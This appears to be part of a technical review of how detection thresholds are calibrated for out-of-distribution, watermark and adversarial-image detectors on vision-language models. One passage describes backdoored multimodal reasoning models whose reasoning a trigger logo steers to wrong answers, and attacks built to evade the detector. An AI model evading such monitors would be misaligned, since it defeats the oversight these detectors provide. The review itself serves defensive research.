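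Tang and colleagues object that using a fixed threshold means assuming scores have the same distribution in every setting, when both their scale and the gap between benign and OOD images can vary. Their detector, CoEvo, uses an adaptive threshold. It also keeps adding negative words, choosing words close to the image if it looks OOD and words far from it if it looks benign. It doesn't learn from images near the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a margin setting of 0.2, for example, it would learn only from images that score below 0.4 or above 0.6.

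With ImageNet as the in-distribution data and four OOD datasets of wildlife, scenes and textures, CoEvo missed 10.2% of OOD images, compared with 18.9% for AdaNeg and 25.4% for NegLabel. On OOD images that more closely resemble ImageNet classes, CoEvo missed only slightly fewer than AdaNeg (64.6% compared with 67.5%), and its AUROC was slightly lower than AdaNeg's.

CoEvo differs from AdaNeg in several ways, so this comparison doesn't show how much the threshold contributes. Tang and colleagues also ran CoEvo with nine fixed thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and the adaptive threshold outperformed all of them. This is the most direct test of the threshold in any of the three systems. But it used only ImageNet as in-distribution data, so it doesn't test their main argument, that the best fixed value changes from one setting to another.

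They also varied the mix of ImageNet photographs and OOD scenes from the SUN dataset. The table gives the share of OOD images missed.

| OOD share of the stream | NegLabel | AdaNeg | CoEvo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 23.0% | 28.0% | 17.0% |
| 91% | 20.5% | 14.0% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 21.6% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| 9% | 25.9% | 10.1% | 5.8% |
| 1% | 19.7% | 17.4% | 14.8% |

CoEvo was the best of the three throughout, but its advantage over NegLabel, which doesn't adapt, shrank from 16 percentage points in the equal mix to 5 when only 1% of images were OOD. This could have happened because the threshold started to put benign images among the negative examples, or because there were few OOD images to learn from. Tang and colleagues don't report a test with no OOD images.

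CoEvo also did well on very short streams, missing 4% of the OOD images in a stream of 50 benign and 40 OOD images. Tang and colleagues note that this test is easier than it looks, because so few images cover only a small part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

### Learning from mistaken labels

When a detector learns from labels that its own threshold supplies, mistakes can build up. Cao and colleagues showed this with Tent, a method that adjusts part of CLIP's image encoder using the images that the threshold accepts as benign. They used CIFAR-10 for the benign images and house numbers for the OOD images. Unmodified CLIP caught 98% of the house numbers, but CLIP with Tent caught only 53%. When they used the true labels to keep OOD images out of the training, CLIP with Tent caught 97%.

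At first, the threshold let through only a few house numbers. But OOD images often changed the model about ten times as much as benign ones did. The model gradually gave house numbers higher benign scores, so more of them passed the threshold and entered training.

Ye and colleagues' TTL system also learns from such labels, but it leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged. It gives each class a second text prompt, initially "a photo of a" plus the class name. Training adjusts the opening words so that the prompts match images labelled OOD but not those labelled benign. TTL stores the most useful of these prompts and lowers an image's benign score when the image resembles one of them.

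The labels come from the original MCM scores, so what the prompts learn cannot shift the threshold that produces the labels. Wrong labels still affect the prompts. To limit this effect, TTL applies the variance rule again to the images labelled OOD and trains the prompts away from the group that looks less OOD. This second split has the same weakness as the first, because it produces two groups even if every image really is OOD.

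TTL missed 12.5% of OOD images on the ImageNet benchmark, compared with 42.8% for MCM alone. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, TTL missed 2.4% and MCM alone missed 73.1%. Removing the second split, which handles wrong labels, raised TTL's miss rate on ImageNet to 18.4%.

The gains disappear when the original scores are poor. On OOD images closely related to ImageNet classes, MCM had an AUROC of 0.69, and adding TTL lowered it to 0.56. On the same images, TTL raised the AUROC of a stronger detector, FA, from 0.78 to 0.83. An operator without labelled OOD images would find it hard to know whether TTL will help or hurt.

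Ye and colleagues removed TTL's other components one at a time but did not replace the adaptive threshold with a fixed one. They tried batches of 8 to 512 images, and TTL outperformed AdaNeg throughout. Batch size controls how many images go into each training step, while the threshold has its own queue of 512 scores, so these results don't show how well the threshold works when it is set from few scores. Shuffling the images into three orders changed AUROC by less than 0.002. They report no experiments with different shares of OOD images or with none.

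### Following a change in image quality

Snow, blur or a failing sensor can alter both benign and OOD images. Lee, Yang and colleagues designed a detector called DART for this situation. It keeps two prototypes, one for the average features of images it has labelled benign and one for those it has labelled OOD. DART rates an image as more OOD the closer it is to the OOD prototype relative to the benign one.

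DART scores each batch of images against the current prototypes, splits the scores with a weighted form of Otsu's rule, discards outliers and averages the features of each group. It then moves each prototype a fifth of the way towards the new average. The first batch has no prototypes to be scored against, so the CLIP version splits the MCM scores instead.

With CLIP and ImageNet, DART missed an average of 1.4% of OOD images across five OOD datasets, compared with 10.5% for AdaNeg. When the researchers applied 15 kinds of severe corruption to both benign and OOD images, DART missed 8.8% of the OOD images and AdaNeg missed 66.6%.

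These are large gains, but the test conditions favoured DART. Every batch contained exactly 100 benign and 100 OOD images, the mix that suits Otsu's rule best. The researchers also computed FPR95 separately for each batch, using a threshold set from that batch's true labels. The figures aren't comparable with those for CoEvo and TTL. MCM missed only 14% of uncorrupted OOD images in this study, against about 43% in the other two, although four of the five OOD datasets were the same.

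Lee, Yang and colleagues tested other mixes with an ordinary image classifier in place of CLIP, using ImageNet and wildlife photographs.

| OOD share of each batch | AUROC | OOD images missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.94 | 23% |
| 10% | 0.70 | 69% |

The collapse comes at a higher OOD share than in the worked example, probably because real scores overlap more than two normal distributions four standard deviations apart. It also affects AUROC, which would not change if the threshold were badly placed but the scores stayed the same. Here the threshold determines the prototypes, so a bad split also makes the scores worse.

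A partial remedy is to make the first five batches half OOD and then move the prototypes more slowly. With this change, AUROC stayed at 0.96 with 10% OOD images and was 0.89 with 1%. The remedy requires no labels, but the operator has to ensure that half of the first thousand images are OOD. An operator who can do that already has OOD examples and could use them to check a threshold directly. There is no test with 0% OOD images.

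DART can't start from a single image, because one score cannot form two groups. For streams that arrive one image at a time, the researchers first gave it a small balanced set of images, then assigned each new image to the nearer prototype without Otsu's rule. With 20 initial images, AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.94 across the five OOD datasets, compared with 0.91 to above 0.99 for full batches.

Changes in the kind of OOD image caused less trouble. When one OOD dataset abruptly replaced another, performance fell modestly. Batches that mixed two OOD datasets gave AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.95, but mixing all five lowered the AUROC to 0.68.

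The worst result came from corrupting benign images severely and OOD images slightly. AUROC fell to 0.003, meaning DART had swapped the two groups almost completely. DART has a check for swapped prototypes, but the check relies on the classifier's confidence, which was probably lower for the badly corrupted benign images than for the clearer OOD ones. The researchers consider such a difference in corruption unlikely when all the images come from the same environment.

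The DART experiments varied the starting score, outlier filter and averaging speed, among other settings, but never replaced Otsu's rule with another way of choosing the threshold. It is therefore unknown how much of DART's gain depends on that rule.

### Keeping the threshold fixed

A detector can also learn from incoming images without re-estimating its threshold. DCAC (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores images whose class the model is unsure about, which it identifies as those whose predicted probabilities have entropy above the 95th percentile for in-distribution training images. If the incoming images were benign and similar to the training data, about 5% would still be stored, even if no OOD image ever arrived.

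Adding DCAC to CSP, a detector similar to NegLabel, reduced the share of OOD images missed on the ImageNet benchmark from 17.5% to 14.3%. CoEvo reached 10.9% when it started from the same detector, though the two systems also differ in how they use the images they store. DCAC's threshold requires in-distribution training images, which many CLIP users don't have, and Tang and colleagues' objection to fixed thresholds also applies to it. For example, if a new camera lowered CLIP's confidence on every photograph, DCAC would store far more than 5% of benign images.

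## Thresholds with a statistical guarantee and the condition it rests on

Conformal calibration uses a set of benign inputs to choose τ so that the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to average at most a target α. The guarantee holds for any score and any distribution of scores. Detectors that re-estimate τ from unlabelled images have no such guarantee.

The guarantee holds as long as new benign inputs are exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that shuffling them all together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. It generally fails when the calibration photos come from an old camera and later photos come from a new one.

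### From a rank to a p-value

A conformal detector compares the score of a new input x with the scores of n benign calibration inputs and computes a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs with s(xᵢ) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags x when p(x) ≤ α. For example, if three of 200 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(200 + 1), or about 2%. The detector flags the image at a target α of 5% but not at 1%.

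The proof takes a few lines. Suppose x is benign and exchangeable with the calibration inputs. The detector applies the same scoring function to all n + 1 inputs, so their scores are exchangeable too. If no two scores are equal, s(x) is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the highest) to n + 1. Call its rank r. Then p(x) = r/(n + 1), and the detector flags x only if r ≤ k, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. The probability of a false alarm is therefore

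P(r ≤ k) = k/(n + 1) ≤ α

Ties can only raise the p-value, so they never add false alarms.

The rule sets the threshold τ at the k-th highest calibration score. With 200 inputs and a 5% target, τ is the tenth highest score, and the average false-alarm rate is 10/201, or 4.98%. The plain quantile rule leaves ten scores above τ instead of nine, so its average can reach 11/201, or 5.5%. The difference matters more for small calibration sets. SAEgis has two of its 100 calibration scores above τ, so its false-alarm rate could average 3/101, or nearly 3%, against a target of 2%.

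With n calibration inputs, the p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). A detector therefore needs at least 19 calibration inputs for a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target, and with fewer it never flags anything.

The calibration images must also be ones the detector was not trained on. A network tends to give its own training images lower anomaly scores than new in-distribution images, so calibrating on them would set τ too low. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) avoids this by splitting the in-distribution data into training and calibration sets. Its detector transforms an image, for instance by rotating it, measures how far the network's response is from what it learned to produce for in-distribution images, and sums these errors over several random transformations. The transformations for calibration and test images come from the same distribution, because otherwise the scores would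 not be exchangeable even if the images were.

### The rate that one calibration set gives

The 4.98% figure is an average over all the calibration sets an operator might have drawn. An operator has only one set, and Reehorst and Schniter (2025), in *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*, point out that the average guarantee doesn't apply to that one set.

The rate for one set follows a known distribution if the calibration inputs are independent draws. Replace each calibration score with the share of all benign inputs that score higher. These n shares are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. When τ is the k-th highest score, the false-alarm rate is the k-th smallest share, so

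false-alarm rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k)

For n = 200 and α = 5%, the distribution is Beta(10, 191), with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The operator's own rate has about a 45% chance of exceeding 5%.

To lower that chance, Reehorst and Schniter use a stricter cut-off. They choose the largest k for which the Beta distribution puts at most a probability δ above α. With 200 inputs and δ = 10%, k falls from 10 to 6, so τ becomes the sixth-highest score. The chance of exceeding 5% is then about 6%. (At k = 7 it would be 12%.)

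The table gives the false-alarm rates for a 5% target. The last column uses the stricter cut-off with δ = 10%.

| Calibration inputs | Average rate | Standard deviation (points) | Range in nine cases out of ten | Average rate with the stricter cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.9% | 2.7 | 0.7% to 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 5.0% | 1.5 | 2.7% to 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.0% | 0.7 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 4.1% |
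| 2,000 | 5.0% | 0.5 | 4.2% to 5.8% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 5.0% | 0.2 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 4.7% |

The stricter cut-off lowers the detection rate. In the earlier example of normally distributed scores three standard deviations apart, going from a 5% false-alarm rate to 3% lowers it from 91% to about 87%. With 10,000 calibration inputs, the loss is negligible.

In *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation*, Samaraweera and Shekhar (2026) measured this spread on text that LLaVA wrote about images. Their watermark makes the model choose words from a secret half of its vocabulary more often, and the detector flags a response that contains too many of them. The researchers randomly split 1,000 benign inputs, which here are responses without the watermark, into 200 for calibration and 800 for testing, and repeated the split 20 times.

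At a 5% target, the realised false-alarm rate averaged 4.8% and ranged from 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Chance explains nearly all of this variation, which Samaraweera and Shekhar describe as drift. The expected standard deviation is 1.5 points under the Beta distribution, and 1.7 once we account for measuring each rate on only 800 responses. Random splits of one collection are exchangeable by construction, so an operator should expect this much spread when nothing has changed. The detection rate averaged 78%, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

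### One rule for 37 models

Conformal calibration also makes it possible to compare models whose scores are on different scales. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to build OODConceptBench, which tests whether CLIP-like models recognise unusual concepts. The benchmark has 30,752 images in categories such as recent products, fictional objects and culturally specific items, each paired with a short phrase. A model counts as recognising the concept if the cosine similarity between image and phrase exceeds a threshold. A high score is therefore a success here, and the error to control is matching a phrase to an unrelated image.

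Luo and colleagues calibrated every model on the same 2,000 background images, 500 from each of four sets: one of handwritten digits, one of pets and two of small everyday photographs. For each image, they took its highest similarity to any of 553 concept phrases. They set the threshold at the 100th highest of these 2,000 values, so that the probability of a new background image matching at least one phrase would be at most 5%.

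The 37 thresholds ranged from about 0.10 for a SigLIP model to 0.58 for a CLIP model from the smallest-scale DataComp training run. OpenAI's CLIP models had thresholds of about 0.30. Two DataComp models with the same image encoder design had thresholds of 0.34 and 0.25, so design alone doesn't determine the threshold.

The 5% guarantee covers only new images drawn from the same equal mixture of four datasets. The rate can differ between them, as it can between the classes of a single dataset, and could be as high as 20% for one of the four datasets. The guarantee doesn't cover unrelated pictures from web searches or image generators, which are the sources of the benchmark's own images.

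### Photographs, X-rays and web pages

In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to three image watermark detectors when new benign images aren't exchangeable with the calibration set. Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the random noise an image generator starts from. Stable Signature alters the generator's final stage so that its images carry a fixed string of bits, and VideoSeal adds such a string to a finished image. Each detector measures how well an image matches a secret key and flags it as AI-generated if the match is close enough.

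Watermark detectors are a fair comparison for OOD and jailbreak detectors because they also reduce an image to one score and flag it above a threshold calibrated on benign data. They are also useful as a test case because researchers can be sure that a photograph carries no watermark and can draw as many keys as they like, each of which makes a new detector of the same design. Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 keys per method. An OOD score is supposed to depend on what an image shows and a watermark score isn't, so changing the kind of image could well affect an OOD detector more.

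For every key, the researchers calibrated a threshold on 10,000 COCO photographs to a target false-alarm rate of 1%. At that sample size, sampling error has a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points. They then tested each threshold on other images. The table gives the average false-alarm rate across keys and the share of keys with a rate above 1.5%.

| Benign test images | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | VideoSeal |
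|---|---|---|---|
| Other COCO photographs | 1.01%; 0.2% of keys | 1.00%; none | 1.00%; none |
| Textures | 1.10%; 5.2% | 1.23%; 26.4% | 1.00%; 0.6% |
| Web pages | 1.31%; 30.4% | 0.98%; 16.4% | 1.00%; 3.2% |
| Chest X-rays | 1.52%; 40.1% | 0.69%; 10.6% | 0.99%; 11.7% |

The guarantee held almost perfectly on other COCO photographs. On chest X-rays, two in five Tree-Ring keys had false-alarm rates more than 1.5 times the target. Averaging over keys hides much of this problem. Stable Signature's false-alarm rate on web pages averaged 0.98%, just under the target, but one key in six had a rate above 1.5%. A company that uses the watermark has one key, so its false-alarm rate could be well above the average.

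Dao and colleagues attribute these errors to features shared by images of the same kind. If the bits that Stable Signature reads from photographs tend towards a certain pattern, a key close to that pattern will match many photographs by accident. Calibrating on COCO corrects for this in photographs, but the bits read from web pages tend towards other patterns, so the same correction can be too large or too small for them.

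Calibration worsened Tree-Ring's false-alarm rate on X-rays. Tree-Ring's theoretical threshold, which needs no calibration data, was cautious, with average false-alarm rates of 0.29% on COCO and 0.48% on X-rays. With that threshold, only 4.3% of keys had a rate above 1.5% on X-rays. Calibration loosened the threshold to raise the COCO rate to the 1% target, which pushed the X-ray rate above it.

The largest error was in text, with the detector for Google's SynthID text watermark. The researchers used 10,000 web passages to calibrate the version they believe is in use, again for a 1% false positive rate. It flagged 0.4% of Wikipedia articles but an average of 34% of human-written Python files, and the rate on Python files exceeded 1.5% for every one of the 1,000 keys. Prompts from real users can differ from a curated calibration set just as Python files differ from web passages.

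Exchangeability can also weaken over time. Dao and colleagues used photographs uploaded to Wikimedia Commons between 2013 and 2025, calibrating on one year and testing on later years. For Stable Signature, the share of keys above 1.5% grew as the gap between the calibration and test years widened. For Tree-Ring and VideoSeal, the share stayed close to the level expected from chance.

If only part of the benign traffic is new, the rise in false alarms is limited. Suppose 90% of benign traffic is still exchangeable with the calibration set and the detector flags all of the other 10%. At a 5% target, the false-alarm rate would be 0.9 × 5% + 10%, or 14.5%. An operator who can estimate the share of unfamiliar benign traffic can therefore calculate the worst-case false-alarm rate.

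Reehorst and Schniter's stricter cut-off doesn't help here, because it also assumes that new inputs come from the calibration distribution. Dao and colleagues propose a threshold that relies on the randomness of the watermark key instead of calibration data. For any fixed image, a watermark's theoretical threshold can limit the share of keys that would falsely flag it. If that share is at most 0.0025%, then at most 0.5% of keys can have a false-alarm rate above 0.5%, since otherwise the average over keys would be too high. With this threshold, no key had a false-alarm rate above 1.5% on any dataset, and the image detectors still caught at least 99.9% of watermarked images. OOD and jailbreak detectors can't use this method because they have no random secret key.

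### Reweighting the calibration data

If the new setting has the same kinds of benign input in different proportions, an operator can restore the guarantee by weighting the calibration inputs. Statisticians know this as conformal prediction under covariate shift. The weight w(x) is the density ratio, which is how common an input like x is in the new setting divided by how common it was in the calibration data. The p-value becomes

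p(x) = [w(x) + sum of w(xᵢ) over calibration inputs with s(xᵢ) ≥ s(x)] / [w(x) + sum of all w(xᵢ)]

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. If the weights are exactly right, false alarms again average at most α.

Suppose a calibration set has 160 daytime photos and 40 taken at night, and the threshold τ flags 2% of benign photos by day and 17% by night, or 5% overall. At a new site where half the photos are taken at night, the same threshold would flag 9.5% of benign photos. Weighting each daytime calibration photo by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each night photo by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 raises τ until the rate for the new mix is about 5%.

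Weighting makes the threshold less certain, because 40 night photos now carry half the weight. A common measure of the effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is 128 here instead of 200. If 95% of the new site's photos were taken at night, it would be 44.

In this example the weights follow from known proportions. More often the operator must estimate them, usually by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones and converting its probabilities into ratios. The guarantee then depends on how accurate those probabilities are. If the new inputs include attacks, the classifier will give extra weight to benign calibration inputs that resemble attacks. Those are likely to have high scores, so τ rises and more attacks get through. If the operator can collect new inputs known to be benign, it is simpler to recalibrate on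 them.

Reweighting also requires the calibration set to contain every kind of benign input that will appear later. If it contains only photographs of street scenes and kitchens, no weights can make them represent chest X-rays. The true density ratio for an X-ray would be practically infinite, which pushes its p-value to 1. The detector would then keep its false-alarm guarantee but never flag any X-ray. A classifier's estimate of the ratio would probably be finite and wrong, making the detector's behavior unpredictable.

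### The detection rate on an unknown attack

Like the plain quantile rule, conformal calibration controls only false alarms, even when exchangeability holds exactly. With a 5% false-alarm target, a detector that assigned random scores would satisfy the guarantee but have a detection rate of only 5%. Because a useful detector has to let most benign inputs through, an attacker can look for attacks whose scores resemble those of benign inputs.

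In OODConceptBench, all 37 models had the same guarantee, a 5% limit on false matches, but the share of concepts they recognised ranged from 1.3% to 79.8%. The DataComp model with the threshold of 0.58 recognised the fewest, because it gave such high similarities to unrelated pictures that almost no correct match could exceed them.

*Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for attacks in which someone fine-tunes a vision-language model so that a trigger in an image, such as a logo, turns its written reasoning towards a wrong answer. The detector looks for places where the model's preferred answer changes sharply although its word choice shows little uncertainty. Its threshold comes from 50 clean reasoning traces for each model and dataset, with a 5% target.

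On one set of questions about images, the detector caught at least 98% of successful attacks of four published types. The researchers then designed attacks to evade it. When these attacks moved the reasoning towards the wrong answer in several small steps, the detection rate on the same questions fell to 78%, although the calibration rule and target were unchanged.

### Updating the threshold from human labels

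Limiting the share of missed inputs requires examples of what the detector misses. Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak (2024), in *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback*, get them from an expert who labels inputs while the system is running. (The "false positives" in their title are OOD inputs that the detector lets through, or misses.) The method works as follows:

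1. At the start, the detector sends every input to the expert.
2. Once it has a usable threshold, it sends every input it flags and a random fifth of those it lets through.
3. It uses the OOD inputs found so far to estimate the miss rate at each candidate threshold. Those found among the inputs it let through count five times, to make up for the four in five that nobody checked.
4. It picks the highest τ for which the estimated miss rate plus a safety margin is at most 5%.

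The margin shrinks as the expert finds more OOD inputs, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number. It is wide enough to hold, with a chosen probability, for all thresholds and times simultaneously, so the detector can adjust τ after every label without invalidating the guarantee.

The guarantee assumes independent inputs, correct labels and a fixed distribution of OOD inputs. It still holds if the benign inputs or the proportion of OOD inputs change. The method therefore tolerates the shifts that break conformal calibration, but new kinds of attack can invalidate the guarantee. The method keeps false alarms as low as the limit on misses allows, but sets no upper limit on them.

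The main drawback is the amount of labelling. In simulations where 20% of inputs were OOD, the expert had to label about 1,770 inputs before the detector could let any through unchecked. With 2.5% OOD, the expert had to label about 14,170. In both cases, about 354 of the labelled inputs were OOD. If the expert also needed to see 354 attacks where one input in a thousand is an attack, they would have to label about 354,000 inputs. The simulations also used a narrower margin than the proof requires, because Vishwakarma and colleagues found the theoretical margin too pessimistic in practice.

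They also tested a change in the OOD inputs, with CIFAR-10 as the benign data. The OOD images were digits, house numbers and textures for the first 50,000 inputs, then scenes and everyday objects. After the switch, the old labels gave a misleading estimate, and the miss rate exceeded 5% until enough new labels had accumulated. Using only the most recent OOD inputs shortened this period, but a small window keeps the safety margin wide, which causes more false alarms.

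For safety-critical applications, they suggest restarting the detector if the estimated miss rate exceeds 5% even after subtracting the margin. The detector then discards its old labels and goes back to sending every input to the expert.

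## Carrying an adversarial-image threshold to another image domain or attack

Many detectors of adversarial images learn from a sample of attacks and set their threshold using clean (unaltered) images. They can fail when images come from a new domain, such as medicine, or when attackers switch to another method. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* tested its detector, SAEgis, on both changes without refitting the threshold.

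### How SAEgis scores an image

A vision-language model represents an image as a series of tokens, each a long list of numbers for one part of the image. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, then tries to reconstruct the original list from them. The dictionary in SAEgis has 32,768 features, at most 64 of which can be active on any one token. The researchers trained autoencoders at nine places in Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 500,000 ordinary samples.

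One might expect altered images to be harder to reconstruct, but the reconstruction error was nearly the same for clean and altered images. What differs is which features become active. SAEgis finds the relevant ones by comparing 800 clean images with 100 altered ones:

1. For each feature and image, it multiplies the feature's highest activation on any token by log(1 + the number of tokens where the feature is active).
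2. It averages these values over the altered images and subtracts the average over the clean images.
3. It keeps the 256 features with the largest differences.

The logarithm stops a weak feature that covers the whole image from outweighing a strong one in a small area.

The detection score ignores how strong the activations are and just counts them. For an image x with a set of tokens T, it is

N(x) = (1/|T|) Σₜ (number of the 256 features active on token t)

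The threshold τ is the 98th percentile of this score on another 100 clean images. An ensemble version averages the counts from three layers of the model and sets one threshold on that average.

Altered images define the score by determining which features count, but they don't directly influence the threshold. In an earlier detector, NEARSIDE, adversarial inputs also help set the threshold. *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via a Single Vector* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) takes the average difference between a model's hidden states for adversarial and benign inputs. NEARSIDE scores an input by how far its hidden state extends in that direction, and its threshold is halfway between the average scores of the two groups.

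A threshold set halfway between the mean benign and attack scores depends on how strong the training attacks were. Suppose benign scores have a mean of 0 and attack scores a mean of 3, and both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The threshold is then 1.5, which flags 7% of benign inputs and catches 93% of attacks. If the training attacks' scores had a mean of 5 instead, the threshold would be 2.5, and it would catch only 69% of attacks whose scores have a mean of 3.

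The dense baseline, a comparison detector for SAEgis, is built on the same idea but has no autoencoder. It compares an image's hidden states with the average clean state and the average altered state. Its threshold has the same 2% target on clean images.

### Another image domain

The experiments used two sets of natural images, NIPS17 (from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks) and LLaVA-Instruct-150K, and one set of medical images. The attacks were SSA-CWA and two newer, stronger ones, M-Attack and FOA-Attack.

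In-domain tests used one image set and one attack. Cross-domain tests took the features and the threshold from one image set and the test images from another, with the same attack. Cross-attack tests kept the image set and changed the attack. No test changed both the image set and the attack, although a deployed detector could easily face both changes at once.

The paper reports recall (the detection rate) and precision (the share of flagged images that are altered). Each test had 100 clean and 100 altered images, so a detector that flags everything still has a precision of 50%. With a recall of R% and a precision of P, a detector flags R × (1 − P)/P clean images. For example, when the dense baseline moved from LLaVA to medical images under SSA-CWA, it had a precision of 50.5% at full recall, so it flagged 98 of the 100 clean images.

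The table shows the other results, converted in the same way. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate, then the detection rate. The table omits M-Attack, whose results were similar to FOA-Attack's.

| Calibrated on → tested on | Attack | Dense baseline | SAEgis, one layer | SAEgis, ensemble | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 → medical | SSA-CWA | 4%; 93% | 16%; 90% | 1%; 93% | 2%; 90% |
| NIPS17 → medical | FOA-Attack | 0%; 69% | 1%; 82% | 1%; 92% | 2%; 84% |
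| LLaVA → medical | SSA-CWA | 98%; 100% | 41%; 92% | 13%; 97% | 2%; 89% |
| LLaVA → medical | FOA-Attack | 29%; 92% | 1%; 72% | 2%; 93% | 2%; 83% |
| Medical → NIPS17 | SSA-CWA | 63%; 100% | 1%; 87% | 3%; 100% | 2%; 91% |
| Medical → NIPS17 | FOA-Attack | 97%; 100% | 5%; 98% | 22%; 100% | 2%; 67% |
| Medical → LLaVA | SSA-CWA | 94%; 100% | 0%; 78% | 2%; 100% | 2%; 48% |
| Medical → LLaVA | FOA-Attack | 100%; 100% | 12%; 95% | 16%; 99% | 2%; 28% |

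Every detector had an in-domain false-alarm rate between 0% and 7%, which sampling error could explain with so few images. Over all twelve cross-domain tests, the false-alarm rate averaged 59% for the dense baseline and just under 8% for both the single-layer and ensemble versions of SAEgis. The ensemble had fewer false alarms than the single-layer version going from LLaVA to medical images, but more going from medical to natural images. It detected 96% of attacks on average, compared with 85% for the single-layer version.

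The ensemble's average precision in these tests was 93%, but it would be about 1% if only one image in a thousand were altered.

The row for transfer from NIPS17 to medical images under FOA-Attack probably overstates how well SAEgis performs, because the researchers used that same test to choose the layers and the number of features.

### The same images can score higher or lower

The paper plots the scores for three cases in which SAEgis did badly with a single layer. The first is the move from LLaVA to medical images under the SSA-CWA attack. Clean medical images activated more of the 256 features than clean LLaVA images did, so 41% of them scored above the old threshold and were falsely flagged.

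The second plot uses the same two image sets, with M-Attack instead of SSA-CWA. This time the medical images' scores fell, so the threshold was too high for them. SAEgis caught only 66% of altered images, with 1% false alarms.

Both cases used the same model and the same clean medical images. Only the features differed, because SAEgis had selected them with different attacks. Medical images therefore don't consistently score higher or lower than photographs. An operator who reselects features using newer attacks should expect the threshold to transfer differently too.

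Recalibrating on clean medical images would raise τ in the first case and lower it in the second. The experiments kept the LLaVA threshold, so they don't measure how recalibrating would affect detection. As a rough guide, SAEgis detected 79% of M-Attack images when both its features and its threshold came from medical images.

### A false-alarm rate that never moved

*PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced a detector of the same name that prompts the model with an irrelevant question about each image, such as "Is there a clock?". A linear classifier then detects adversarial images from the model's attention weights, which measure how much each part of the image influences the first word of the answer. The SAEgis paper includes PIP in all its tests.

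PIP seems to fail in the opposite way from the dense baseline, by flagging too few images. When it was moved from medical to LLaVA images under FOA-Attack, its precision was still 93%, but it caught only 28% of altered images. The dense baseline caught all of them in the same test because it flagged every image.

However, PIP's false-alarm rate is suspiciously steady. Its precision and recall imply exactly two false alarms in each of the 27 tests, including the in-domain and cross-attack ones. If the threshold came from 100 other clean images, a typical in-domain test would have less than a one-in-five chance of producing exactly two. A threshold set to flag 2% of the clean test images themselves would produce two every time.

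If PIP's threshold was set that way, its results show how the detector performs after recalibration and don't show that a threshold carries over to new images. The 28% would then be due to overlap between the scores of clean and altered images, rather than a misplaced threshold.

### Another attack

In the cross-attack tests, SAEgis selected its features using SSA-CWA and was then tested on one of the newer attacks, on the same kind of images. The clean images and the threshold stayed the same, so the false-alarm rate could not change. It was between 1% and 3% for the single-layer version. The table gives the detection rates for M-Attack.

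| Detector | NIPS17 | LLaVA | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, projection layer, features chosen with M-Attack | 95% | 86% | 79% |
| SAEgis, projection layer, features chosen with SSA-CWA | 35% | 58% | 30% |
| SAEgis, first vision layer, features chosen with SSA-CWA | 91% | 98% | 83% |
| SAEgis, ensemble, features chosen with SSA-CWA | 99% | 99% | 90% |
| Dense baseline, projection layer, trained on SSA-CWA | 4% | 35% | 88% |

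When SAEgis uses only one layer, it is normally the projection layer, which passes image information to the language model. The third failure plot shows this layer's scores on NIPS17, where detection fell to 35%. Clean calibration and test images had similar scores, so the threshold was set correctly. But images altered by M-Attack scored much like clean ones, so no other threshold would have separated them well.

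Changing the layer solved most of the problem. At the first vision layer, which responds to textures and edges, the three attacks had many of their 256 selected features in common. Deeper in the model, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which work in similar ways, still shared most of their features, but SSA-CWA shared fewer and fewer with them. Plausibly, all three attacks leave similar fine-grained traces in the pixels but change the overall content of the image in different ways.

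Other detectors' detection rates also vary between attacks at a fixed threshold. *VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) compared eight detectors for CLIP on five attacks. Each detector's threshold was set on 50,000 clean ImageNet images for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and all eight met that target on 100,000 others. TTP, which uses changes in CLIP's response when the image is padded, caught 99.6% of images altered by AutoAttack but 59% of those altered by APGD-DLR. For CSR, which looks at how the image's features change after filtering, the figures were 99% and 19%.

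The paper's own detector, VoteAlign, caught at least 99.5% of the adversarial images from each attack and falsely flagged 27 of the 100,000 clean images. It flags an image only if the average of three scores computed from CLIP's internal features exceeds the threshold τ and a separate linear classifier agrees. The classifier can prevent a false alarm on a clean image that scores higher than many attacks. Raising τ enough to do the same would miss those attacks.

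VoteAlign had an easier task than SAEgis in one respect, because all five attacks target the same CLIP classifier and change each pixel by at most the same small amount. VoteAlign was also trained on 8,000 pairs of clean and altered images from one of the five, PGD-40.

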